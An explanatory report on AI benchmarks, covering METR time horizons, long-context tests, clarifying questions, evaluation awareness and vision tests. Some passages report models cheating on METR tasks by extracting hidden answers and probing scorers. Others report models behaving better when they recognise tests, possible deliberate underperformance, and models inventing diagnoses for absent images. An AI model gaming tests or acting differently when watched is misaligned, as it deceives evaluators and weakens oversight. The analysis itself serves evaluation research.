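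Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They used the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, based on which models solved it, and how that difficulty rises with human time. Their formula replaces log₂ t with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), that all the models share. The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Its predictions for results left out of the fit were also more accurate than those from METR's method.

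In practice, a model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. The flat stretch covers almost four doublings, and the best models crossed it between the first GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the growth in those years took less improvement than the chart suggests. This criticism does not weaken the evidence for recent progress, because later models are past the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and they recommend the same check for any suite with longer tasks, which could have another flat or steep stretch.

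*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, by Gregory Lewis, makes a more general objection. A benchmark may show which of two models is better without showing how much better, because a small gain in score can reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. In Understanding AI's comparison, GPT-5's three-hour tasks are 5,400 times as long as GPT-2's two-second tasks, but they aren't necessarily 5,400 times harder in any other sense. The horizon is at least measured in a unit that has meaning outside the test. An employer can use it to judge whether a model can take on a two-day programming job without assuming that ability is proportional to hours.

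### Running time and reliability

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how long a person would take, not how long the model works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. An agent might finish a 16-hour task in an afternoon, or run for days on a task that would take a person a few hours. Usage logs, rather than time horizons, can show how long agents run in everyday use.

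The horizon doesn't measure reliability either. A 50% success rate would be useless for most unattended work, and it is an average over tasks with very different success rates. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around its horizon on the older suite. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

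This pattern limits what an owner can gain by running the agent again. If every task were a coin flip, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. If a third of the tasks always succeed, a third never do and the rest are coin flips, that figure falls to 62.5%. The owner also needs a way to recognize the successful attempt, and most office work doesn't come with a scoring program as METR's tasks do.

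### Tasks that need judgment

The scoring program is also the main reason to doubt that the horizons apply to other work. METR rates its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which are ways a task can resemble untidy real work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the average score is 3.2 and that no task scores above 8. The 2025 paper found that models did much worse on the messier tasks. METR later found that agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

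Training may widen the difference. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful attempts, which is easiest when a computer can check success immediately, as it can in programming and mathematics. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which focus on programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

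METR has begun to test such work directly. METR (2026) used five tasks to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Another required the model to judge the quality of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

The November update included judgment tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

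In the same account, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if the bar is lower than the standard METR would require for work it put to use. The ratings suggest that models have made some progress on judgment, but a borderline pass doesn't mean a model produced a usable evaluation. There are still too few judgment tasks to calculate a doubling time for them.

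Tests on companies' own work give similar results. OpenAI reported in November that its models do less well on tasks its employees assign them than on the tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the institute expects of an employee, although the two models in the title lead the institute's index of general capability.

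Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. The estimated 80% horizons are about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are roughly 9 and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

That comparison has two weaknesses. Naam estimated the longer horizons from Epoch AI's index, rather than taking them from METR's measurements. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If 15% of employees' requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If a quarter were impossible, it could never reach 80%, however short the tasks. There is good evidence that models do worse on everyday work than on METR's suite, but a ratio of 33 or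 41 could be due in large part to the choice of tasks.

The gains on work that a computer can check still stand. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, and limited that judgment to verifiable tasks. METR relied mainly on the training contest and on information from Anthropic, which also had a chance to edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

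### Unaided capability only

During a METR run, nobody watches the agent or answers its questions, and the harness lets it act until it finishes or reaches a limit. The horizon is therefore a good measure of what an agent can do unaided, but it doesn't measure how much autonomy people grant.

The horizon is also a poor measure of self-directed action, because each run is scored only as a success or a failure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

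If METR counts such a run as a success, the horizon includes tasks the model didn't do as intended. If METR counts it as a failure, the model gets no credit for a task it might have completed honestly, and the score doesn't show that it broke a rule. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. METR also believes the prompts in a harness can influence how often a model cheats.

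## Tests of context-awareness in language models

The tasks in METR's suite come with written instructions, but much other work depends on a fact buried in an old document or a wish the user never stated. Context-awareness covers at least three abilities, which researchers test separately: using facts spread through a long input, working out what a user wants from an incomplete request, and recognizing the situation the model itself is in, especially whether someone is testing it. Progress on the first two makes a model more useful, but when a model gets better at recognizing tests, its results on other tests become harder to trust.

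### Facts spread through a long input

A language model draws on earlier text through attention, a calculation it repeats in every layer of its network. For each token the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what information would help at this point, the key represents what kind of information a token offers, and the value is the information itself. The model compares the current token's query q with the key kᵢ of every token so far and turns the results into weights:

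sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

To compute q · kᵢ, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Here d is the length of each list, and n is the number of tokens so far. The model then averages all the values, weighted by aᵢ.

Distance doesn't appear in these formulas, although most models also mix information about position into the queries and keys. A word on the first page can therefore affect the output as directly as the previous word. But the weights must add up to 1, so irrelevant tokens receive some of the weight. Suppose the one relevant token scores 10 and every other token scores 0. The relevant token gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, 18% among 100,000, and only 2% among a million. A single misleading token that also scores 10 would roughly halve the relevant token's share, even in the shortest text. Real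 models run many of these calculations in parallel and can learn to separate the scores more sharply, so the relevant token's share need not fall this steeply. The size of the context window limits how many tokens can enter the sum, but it doesn't measure how well the model picks out the relevant ones.

*Beyond Context Length* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, among models with context windows of up to a million tokens. A million tokens is about 1,500 A4 pages, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. But in RULER, a 2024 test that *Beyond Context Length* cites, most models could work effectively with no more than half the length their developers claimed.

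The simplest long-input test hides one sentence in a long text and asks about it. A tester might insert "the spare key is under the blue flowerpot" into a novel and ask where the spare key is. The question and the sentence share unusual words, so a word processor's search function would do nearly as well. In harder tests, a keyword search isn't enough. Some split the answer between distant passages, mentioning on page 40 that Marta has the spare key and on page 900 that she works in room 12. Others avoid shared keywords, for example by asking which character has been to Egypt when the text mentions only that Ines photographed the Great Sphinx.

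*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compared questions that need one piece of evidence with questions that need two, and scored the answer and the evidence together. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) made a similar comparison on much shorter inputs by adding irrelevant text. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of options, alongside two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

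| Model | What the question needs | Score by input length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Gemini 3 model | One fact | 100% at every length up to 1 million characters | *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* |
| The same Gemini 3 model | Two facts combined | 93% at 1 million characters | *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* |
| Jev | Varied questions about long documents | 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, 74.5% at about 20,000 | *General Decision Models* |
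| GPT-4.1 (2025) | One fact | 81% at 1 million characters | *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* |
| o3-mini (2025) | One fact | 31% at 500,000 characters, 19% at 700,000 | *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | One fact | 63.5% at 256 tokens, 57% at 2,048 | *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | Facts combined | 57.5% at 256 tokens, 30.5% at 2,048 | *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* |

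Scores are mainly useful for comparisons within the same test. GPT-4.1 scores lower on 2,048 tokens than on a million characters because answers on the shorter test are correct only if they match the expected wording exactly. The shorter test used 200 questions of each kind, so the 6.5-point fall on single facts could be chance, but the 27-point fall on combined facts is far too large for that.

The Gemini result is a clear improvement on the 2025 models, but a million characters of English is only about 250,000 tokens, or about a quarter of the largest windows. The three models in *General Decision Models* lost accuracy on much shorter inputs, as the length grew from 4,000 to 8,000 to 16,000 tokens on two benchmarks. One was a version of NoLiMa, a test designed to avoid shared keywords. The other, BABILong, scatters simple statements about people's movements among pages from books and then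 asks where one person is, so the wrong statements look much like the right one. All three models did worst when the relevant sentence was near the middle of the text.

Input length is only part of the difficulty. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder in other ways. Models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the easiest versions, but every model's performance collapsed as the questions got harder. Input length can't explain the drop because it stayed the same, but the usual output limit of 16,000 tokens may explain some of it, since harder questions can take more reasoning.

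The number of reasoning steps is not enough to explain the failures either. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 open-weight models on chains of the form "if A then B, if B then C", using random symbols and no irrelevant lines. Most models scored at or near 100% on chains of up to 64 steps. At 128 steps, one small reasoning model fell to 70%, but all five models trained mainly to follow instructions still got every chain right. The main difficulty seems to be selecting the relevant facts, since even small models can combine dozens of facts when every line matters, while much larger ones can fail to combine two when most of the text is irrelevant.

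As text is added, models' gains hold up best on tasks that require finding a single fact. The strongest model also keeps most of its accuracy when it has to combine two facts. Models are still sensitive to order and to material that resembles the answer. Most of these scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

These tests leave out much of what long tasks require. The text is fixed and contains the answer, and the question specifies what to look for. An agent on the second day of a programming task may have to notice, without being prompted, that a warning from the first day now matters. By then its context is full of its own output, including its mistakes, and the software running the agent may have dropped the warning when condensing earlier context. The tests also don't measure whether an agent can retain information from one attempt to the next.

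### Requests with a missing detail

Experiments on incomplete requests usually start with a complete one. Researchers remove or blur a detail, then observe how an agent responds to the new version. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the responses of research agents into three groups. If a user wants a report on the best heat pumps but leaves out the country, an agent may ask which country, state that it is assuming Germany and carry on, or write the report as if nothing were missing. The user can see and correct a stated assumption, so it does little harm. Guessing without saying so is dangerous because the result looks the same as a complete answer.

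*LHAW* (2026) notes that an agent sometimes doesn't need to ask for a missing detail because it can find it by exploring its surroundings, for example by listing the files in a folder. LHAW removes details from long tasks, runs agents on each version several times and compares the outcomes. It counts an omission as benign if agents could infer the missing detail. This distinction matters because a test that rewarded every question would favor an agent that asks for the name of a file it could have looked up.

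The kind of detail matters too. *AM-Bench* (2026) separates missing goals, missing context and missing constraints, and estimates how results would change if agents received the information they ask for:

| Missing or ambiguous information | Estimated gain in tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Goal | 15.4 percentage points |
| Context | 8.0 percentage points |
| Constraint | 1.2 percentage points |

Agents evidently finish most jobs without knowing the constraints. The agent in the earlier example can free up disk space without knowing a constraint such as "keep the backups". Compliance with constraints rose by an estimated 4.5 points, a small gain but larger than those for the other two kinds of information. These estimates of what clarification could achieve come from matched results for fully specified tasks, not from real conversations.

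An agent that asked about everything would be tiresome. LHAW's standard is that it should ask only when the information is worth more than the interruption, which in its simplest form means

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong guess and c is the cost of asking. A 10% chance of wasting two hours is worth 12 minutes on average, which easily justifies a two-minute question. A 5% chance of wasting ten minutes is worth 30 seconds and doesn't. OpenAI claimed roughly this behavior for GPT-6 Astra when it said that the model asks if the answer could change the outcome.

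Counting how often an agent asks questions can't show whether it knows when to ask. If half of 100 requests are vague, an agent that always asks will catch every vague one but ask unnecessarily about the other 50. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask useful questions, therefore reports two figures. Its agent asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly judged whether it needed to ask for 83.95% of all instructions, vague and complete. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed a good deal in how accurately they judged whether to ask. The result is good evidence that training can make agents better at deciding when to ask, at least on instructions like those in the test.

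Agents also have to choose what to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) used 700 incomplete software tasks to estimate how much each category of missing information contributes to success. Its method, the Shapley value, averages what a detail adds over every order in which the agent could learn the details. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither of two details, 50% with only the first, 30% with only the second and 70% with both. The first detail adds 30 points if the agent learns it first and 40 if it learns it second, so its value is 35 points. The second adds 10 or 20, so its value is 15. An agent that can ask only one question should therefore ask for the first detail. Extra questions took up the user's time, and the answers added irrelevant or unusable material to the context, which models handle badly in long-input tests.

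In this experiment, a simulated user answered one round of questions before the work began. Real users are slower, don't always know the answer and sometimes contradict themselves. LHAW includes no conflicting instructions. Usage logs are better evidence of how often deployed agents stop to ask users questions.

### Recognizing a test

A model can also pick up facts about its own situation. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized safety tests and sometimes told the testers so. This evaluation awareness is now common in leading models, and researchers measure it by asking the model whether it is being tested, reading its reasoning or examining its internal state.

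Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested in *EvalDetectBench* whether language models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about them, such as whether the conversation was meant "to accomplish a practical task, or to measure the model's performance". For each model, they chose up to five questions from a list of 20, based on which worked best on a sample of the transcripts. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test, so four out of five gives 0.8. The main result is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

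Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling test transcripts from real ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best. The scores are well above chance, but some of that margin may come from the choice of transcripts. Only 24% of the test transcripts showed agents using tools, compared with 44% of the real ones. A model that called every chat a test and every agent session real would score about 0.60 from that difference alone.

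The wording of the question also has a large effect. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked about their origin. Li and colleagues also found that every model rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those with other models, so scores depend on which model's conversations the researchers collect. They treat their measure as an upper bound because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

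Researchers can read a model's reasoning to see whether it mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. This gives a lower bound on how often the model recognizes tests, since it may recognize one without writing that down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a safety lab, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

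*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, while both scored about the same on most alignment tests. Similar scores are weaker evidence of good behavior when the newer model recognizes more of the tests. Mowshowitz expects future Astra models to be aware of every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course, but an increase from one model to the next isn't enough to establish that.

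At Anthropic, an investigator with tools for interpreting a model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 43% figure is close to Apollo's for GPT-6 Astra, but the two measure different things. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

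*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on whether telling a model it is being tested changes its behavior. The experiment used a honeypot, a task that offers the agent a tempting way to cheat. Adding an opening line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The cheating rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. On a separate programming task not designed as a trap, Fable 5.2 still exploited weaknesses in the scoring. peralice did the work in a couple of days, measured the line's effect in a single environment and calls the results very tentative. But the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating is large, and it fits earlier findings, cited by Li and colleagues, that altering the internal activity associated with awareness of a test can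 shift a model's safety-related behavior.

The consequences for other tests follow from simple arithmetic. If a model recognizes a share a of tests, misbehaves at rate t when it does and at rate r when it doesn't, the measured rate is

a × t + (1 − a) × r

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognizes as tests and in 10% of all other cases. If it recognizes 40% of the tests, researchers will measure a misbehavior rate of 6.4%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognizes 90% of the tests, they will measure 1.9% and may report a large improvement in safety. Both models would still misbehave 10% of the time in real use, provided neither mistakes real use for a test.

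Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse in a simulation because it recognizes that its actions have no consequences there. Evaluation awareness can distort capability scores too, since a model may deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

Developers can't train away a model's ability to recognize tests without risking useful abilities. Much the same clues can point to a test or a real fraud, such as when a model notices that a customer's documents look fake. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude may point out that it seems to be in a test but should behave as though the consequences may be real. Researchers can check whether a model behaves consistently by running the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did with a single line.

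## Tests of whether models use what they see

If someone asks a vision-language model the color of a fire engine in a photo, "red" will usually be right whether or not the model used the photo. A high score on picture questions can therefore mean that the model used the pictures, inferred the answers from the wording, or had the test in its training data. To find out which, researchers repeat the question and change only the picture.

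The simplest control is to withhold the image. A tester can also swap it for a nearly identical one with a different answer, such as a yellow fire engine in the same street, or edit a single detail, such as the number of wheels. A model that uses the image should change its answer, or point out that the image is missing. If the answer stays the same without the image, the model may still have used the image when it was available, since the question's wording alone can lead to the same correct answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats matching answers with and without the image as only an indirect sign that the model ignored it.

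### Questions about pictures that aren't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching a picture. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing pictures without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions that benchmarks often add, most did so at least 90% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from five kinds of missing medical images, 200 times for each kind. It named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or declined to diagnose, and melanoma was among the most common answers. A patient whose upload fails could get a frightening diagnosis instead of a request to send the photo again.

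In a second experiment, four models took six public benchmarks with the images removed and kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. This ratio overstates the problem because models can get some answers right by guessing. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 70% with images would score about 50% by guessing at random, which is 71% of its usual accuracy.

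It is more informative to subtract the score without images from the score with them. The counts that Asadi and colleagues give for three of the benchmarks allow this for two generations of Google's Gemini:

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 18.4 points |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 36.4 points |
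| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 16.7 points |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 39.9 points |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 18.6 points |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 36.7 points |

The contribution of the images roughly doubled on all three benchmarks, although the ordinary scores rose by only 5 to 13 points. This is good evidence that the newer model relies more on pictures. Some of the change could instead come from the newer model responding more often that the picture is missing, which would lower its score in the run without images.

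The text of benchmark questions can contain stronger clues to the answers than the benchmark's builders realize. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on a large public set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading vision model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model can therefore get a top score on this benchmark without seeing the X-rays, though the result doesn't show that the vision models relied on the same clues.

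Benchmark builders often try to remove questions that models can answer without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This filter misses some of those questions, because GPT-5.1 usually did worse with that instruction than when it was given the question as though an image were attached. Asadi and colleagues instead dropped every question that any of three models had answered correctly without an image and without being told to guess. That removed about three quarters of each benchmark. Some of those correct answers were luck, since with five options per question, at least one of three models guessing at random would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions.

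On the remaining questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 81% to 73% on MMMU-Pro, but from 69% to 23% on MicroVQA, close to the 20% expected from guessing. These questions are probably harder than average, so the drop makes the problem look worse than it is. Even so, a model that reads textbook diagrams well may get little information from a microscope image.

Guessing is less likely to succeed when models must answer in their own words. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests models this way with 522 questions about real photos and video clips, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why a person stopped running after a bus. An AI judge accepts an answer only if it meets every point on a list that people wrote. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among the models at 53.6%, compared with 93.1% for people. Without the pictures, it scored 6.6% and got only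 four questions right on all three attempts.

### Image pairs and altered details

MMVP, a test from 2024, uses pairs of photos that look alike to a common type of image encoder but differ in a way that people notice at once, such as which way a dog is facing. Both photos come with the same question and have different answers. A model that ignores the images gives the same answer twice and gets one of the two right, for a score of 50%. If a model sees the difference in a share s of the pairs and ignores it in the rest, it scores

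s + (1 − s) / 2

In *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* (2026), small open models scored from 58% (LLaVA-1.5) to 77% (Qwen2.5-VL) on MMVP. If these figures count photos one at a time, as their size suggests, the two models detected the difference in only about 15% and 54% of the pairs. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes MMVP and similar tests as largely saturated, meaning that the leading models score too high for the tests to separate them.

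Zhang and colleagues tested models on visual differences that, unlike those in MMVP, are hard to put into words. Two of their tasks show a pair of panels, such as two long wavy lines, and ask which numbered parts differ. At medium reasoning effort and above, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference. It also raised no false alarms, because it answered "none" nearly every time, so it would have scored very well on a test made up mostly of matching panels.

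*BabyVision* (2026), which collected visual tasks that young children find easy, suggests that models compress a shape into something like a verbal description, so two slightly different curves can end up with the same description. This explanation comes from reading failed attempts, not from measurements inside the models, but it fits both results.

### Simple shapes, then and now

In 2024 a test called BlindTest asked leading models questions that no sighted person would get wrong, such as whether two circles overlap, and the models often failed. On similar puzzles, the best current models mostly succeed. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested models on 24 kinds of computer-drawn task, including counting points, completing jigsaws and folding shapes, in two versions:

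| Model | Main version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Grok 4.6 | about 30% | under 15% |

The second version differs from the examples *AdaLoop* uses to train its own model. The models in the table had no practice on either version, so their lower scores on the second probably mean that it is harder for them. Scores differ so much between companies' models that a general statement about what "AI" can see is of little use.

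Longer visual searches were much harder for the models of mid-2026. Zhang and colleagues built 17 tasks that nobody can solve at a glance, such as following one rope through a tangle or finding the way through a hedge maze, and used an image generator to make them look like photographs. People got 96.1% of the questions right, taking about 34 seconds on each. GPT-5.5 got 10.6% right and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. When models had to list the points or regions along a path, they usually went wrong within the first two steps. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest made each question nearly 100 times as expensive but raised its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%. It also scored 2.4% with no image, so seeing the images had not improved its score at the lowest setting.

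The test has only 85 images, so a score of 10.6% is nine correct answers, and differences between the models mean little. The gap between the models and people is far too large to be chance. The test predates GPT-6 Astra, and that model's results on clean drawings don't show how it would do on a tangle of rope. A model given a single photo can only process the same patches of the image again, whereas a robot can sometimes move its camera for a better view.

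### Distance, layout and movement

Spatial tests measure whether a model can tell where things are and how they move. *Dual-Pathway Geometry-Aware MLLM for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) describes one of the most widely used, VSI-Bench, as 5,155 questions about 288 real videos filmed from the viewpoint of a person or camera moving through a scene. According to *SpaceMCP* (2026), the questions cover topics including distances, room sizes, directions, routes and the order in which objects appear. A related test, MMSI-Bench, requires the model to combine separate views of a scene, and VSTI-Bench tests whether it can tell how the camera has moved. Some of these questions can be answered by guessing. Anyone who knows ordinary homes can estimate the size of a bedroom without seeing it, but the direction a camera turned is hard to guess.

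Two tests with flat-pack furniture gave very different results. In a test that Epoch AI tracks, models look for an assembly mistake in a photo, such as a bracket facing the wrong way. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), the best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to about 80% with GPT-6 Astra. The other test, Flat-Pack Bench, asks models to keep track of parts through an assembly video. 101.5 The Fox's *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together* reports that people scored more than 94% and the best AI system about 41%. It names GPT-5 among the systems tested, so part of the difference between the two tests' results may come from older models.

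Video seems to be harder for models than photos. In Guo and colleagues' test, 23 of 25 models did worse on clips than on photos, by 7.3 points on average. Some of these failures occur because software often passes only a sample of the frames to the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 points higher when the frame limit rose from 10 to 500.

Judging size and reach is another weak point. GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 overall, but on questions about whether someone or something could reach a place, it scored 22% at its highest setting, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5.5. The 11 categories have fewer than 50 questions each on average, but a 37-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. This score is more relevant than the overall score when choosing a model to guide a robot arm.

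### Floor plans from photographs

Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* gives an agent about 20 interior photos of a flat and asks for a floor plan showing the rooms, their doorways and their relative sizes. The agent works through 50 flats and can keep notes from one to the next. Epoch AI notes that the scoring involves no AI judge. A program turns each plan into a list of which rooms connect and compares it with the real one.

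Half of the score is the Jaccard similarity, the number of connections that both plans contain divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a hall leads to a kitchen, a bedroom and a bathroom, and the kitchen leads to the living room. If an agent gets the first three connections right but attaches the living room to the hall, the two plans share three connections out of five, a similarity of 0.6. The rest of the score covers the number of doors per room, how connected the flat is overall, the numbers of rooms and doors, and orientation. The lab then rescales the total so that a random plan gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

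Progress on this test has been fast. The first version, *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025), found that most models scored at or below the random baseline. GPT-5.5, one of the leaders when the second version came out in May 2026, scores 0.362. Gemini 4 Carbon has since reached 0.586, the same as people, while Claude Opus 5.5 has 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra 0.497. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google promoted for its spatial reasoning, scored no better than a random plan.

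The tie with people should be interpreted cautiously, partly because Andon Labs tested people on only 12 of the flats. A rotated or mirrored copy of the correct plan also gets full marks, although a mirrored plan would send a robot left instead of right. Agents can also do well without locating every doorway in the photos, because they can rely on common patterns, such as bathrooms opening off halls. The best models fill their notes with such patterns. A random baseline doesn't rule this out, but giving an agent only a list of the rooms, without photos, would show how much of the score comes from knowing what flats are usually like.

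### Working on a computer screen

An agent that controls a computer receives screenshots and returns clicks and keystrokes, so it has to act on what it sees. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests this kind of work, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If the score includes partial credit, the share of tasks completed in full is lower. OpenAI compares two of its own models, and determining whether 72.6% is near human level would require testing people on the same tasks.

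It is also unclear how much of the score depends on vision. An agent can rename 300 files with one typed command, and a web page's code often names its buttons and fields in plain text. Agents can take this shortcut on Mind2Web, a set of website tasks, whenever they can read the page's code. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra with an updated Codex harness finishes Mind2Web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the GPT-5.6 Sol set-up, but the speedup is little evidence about vision. An agent has to use vision when the information exists only as pixels, as in a scanned receipt or a drawing whose parts have to line up.

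Zhang and colleagues object that OSWorld mixes coding, reasoning and vision, so nobody can trace a failure to any one of them. Nobody can trace a success to one of them either. Running the agent without screenshots but with its other tools would show which tasks it can complete without vision.

### Sharper sight or better tools

Tools can raise a vision score without any change in the model. Guo and colleagues reran some of their questions inside coding agents, which can crop, enlarge and process an image with code. Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 41.2% to 57.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Gains in Codex were smaller, and the best result there was 59.3%, with GPT-6 Astra. Across all the agents, failures from missed visual cues fell from 154 to 110. Enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth, and failures in judging depth, where a model treats things that overlap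 in the picture as lined up in space, only fell from 102 to 101.

Code made a much larger difference on Zhang and colleagues' tangles and mazes. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 3.5% to 50.6%, with most of the gain on tasks that a program can reduce to measuring and matching. It took about 14 minutes per image, roughly 25 times as long as a person. Agents still need to see well enough to check their tools' results, and these agents missed errors. In one maze, the code treated a shadowed hedge as a path, and the agent accepted a route that ran through it.

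Smaller models also benefit from spatial tools. *ViSRA* (2026) gave them to a small open model and reports gains of 14.4%, 28.6% and 10.2% on three tests of viewpoint and video, counting only the kinds of question that the tools could help with. But according to *SpaceMCP*, systems that rely on tools alone have mostly done worse than models trained further on spatial tasks.

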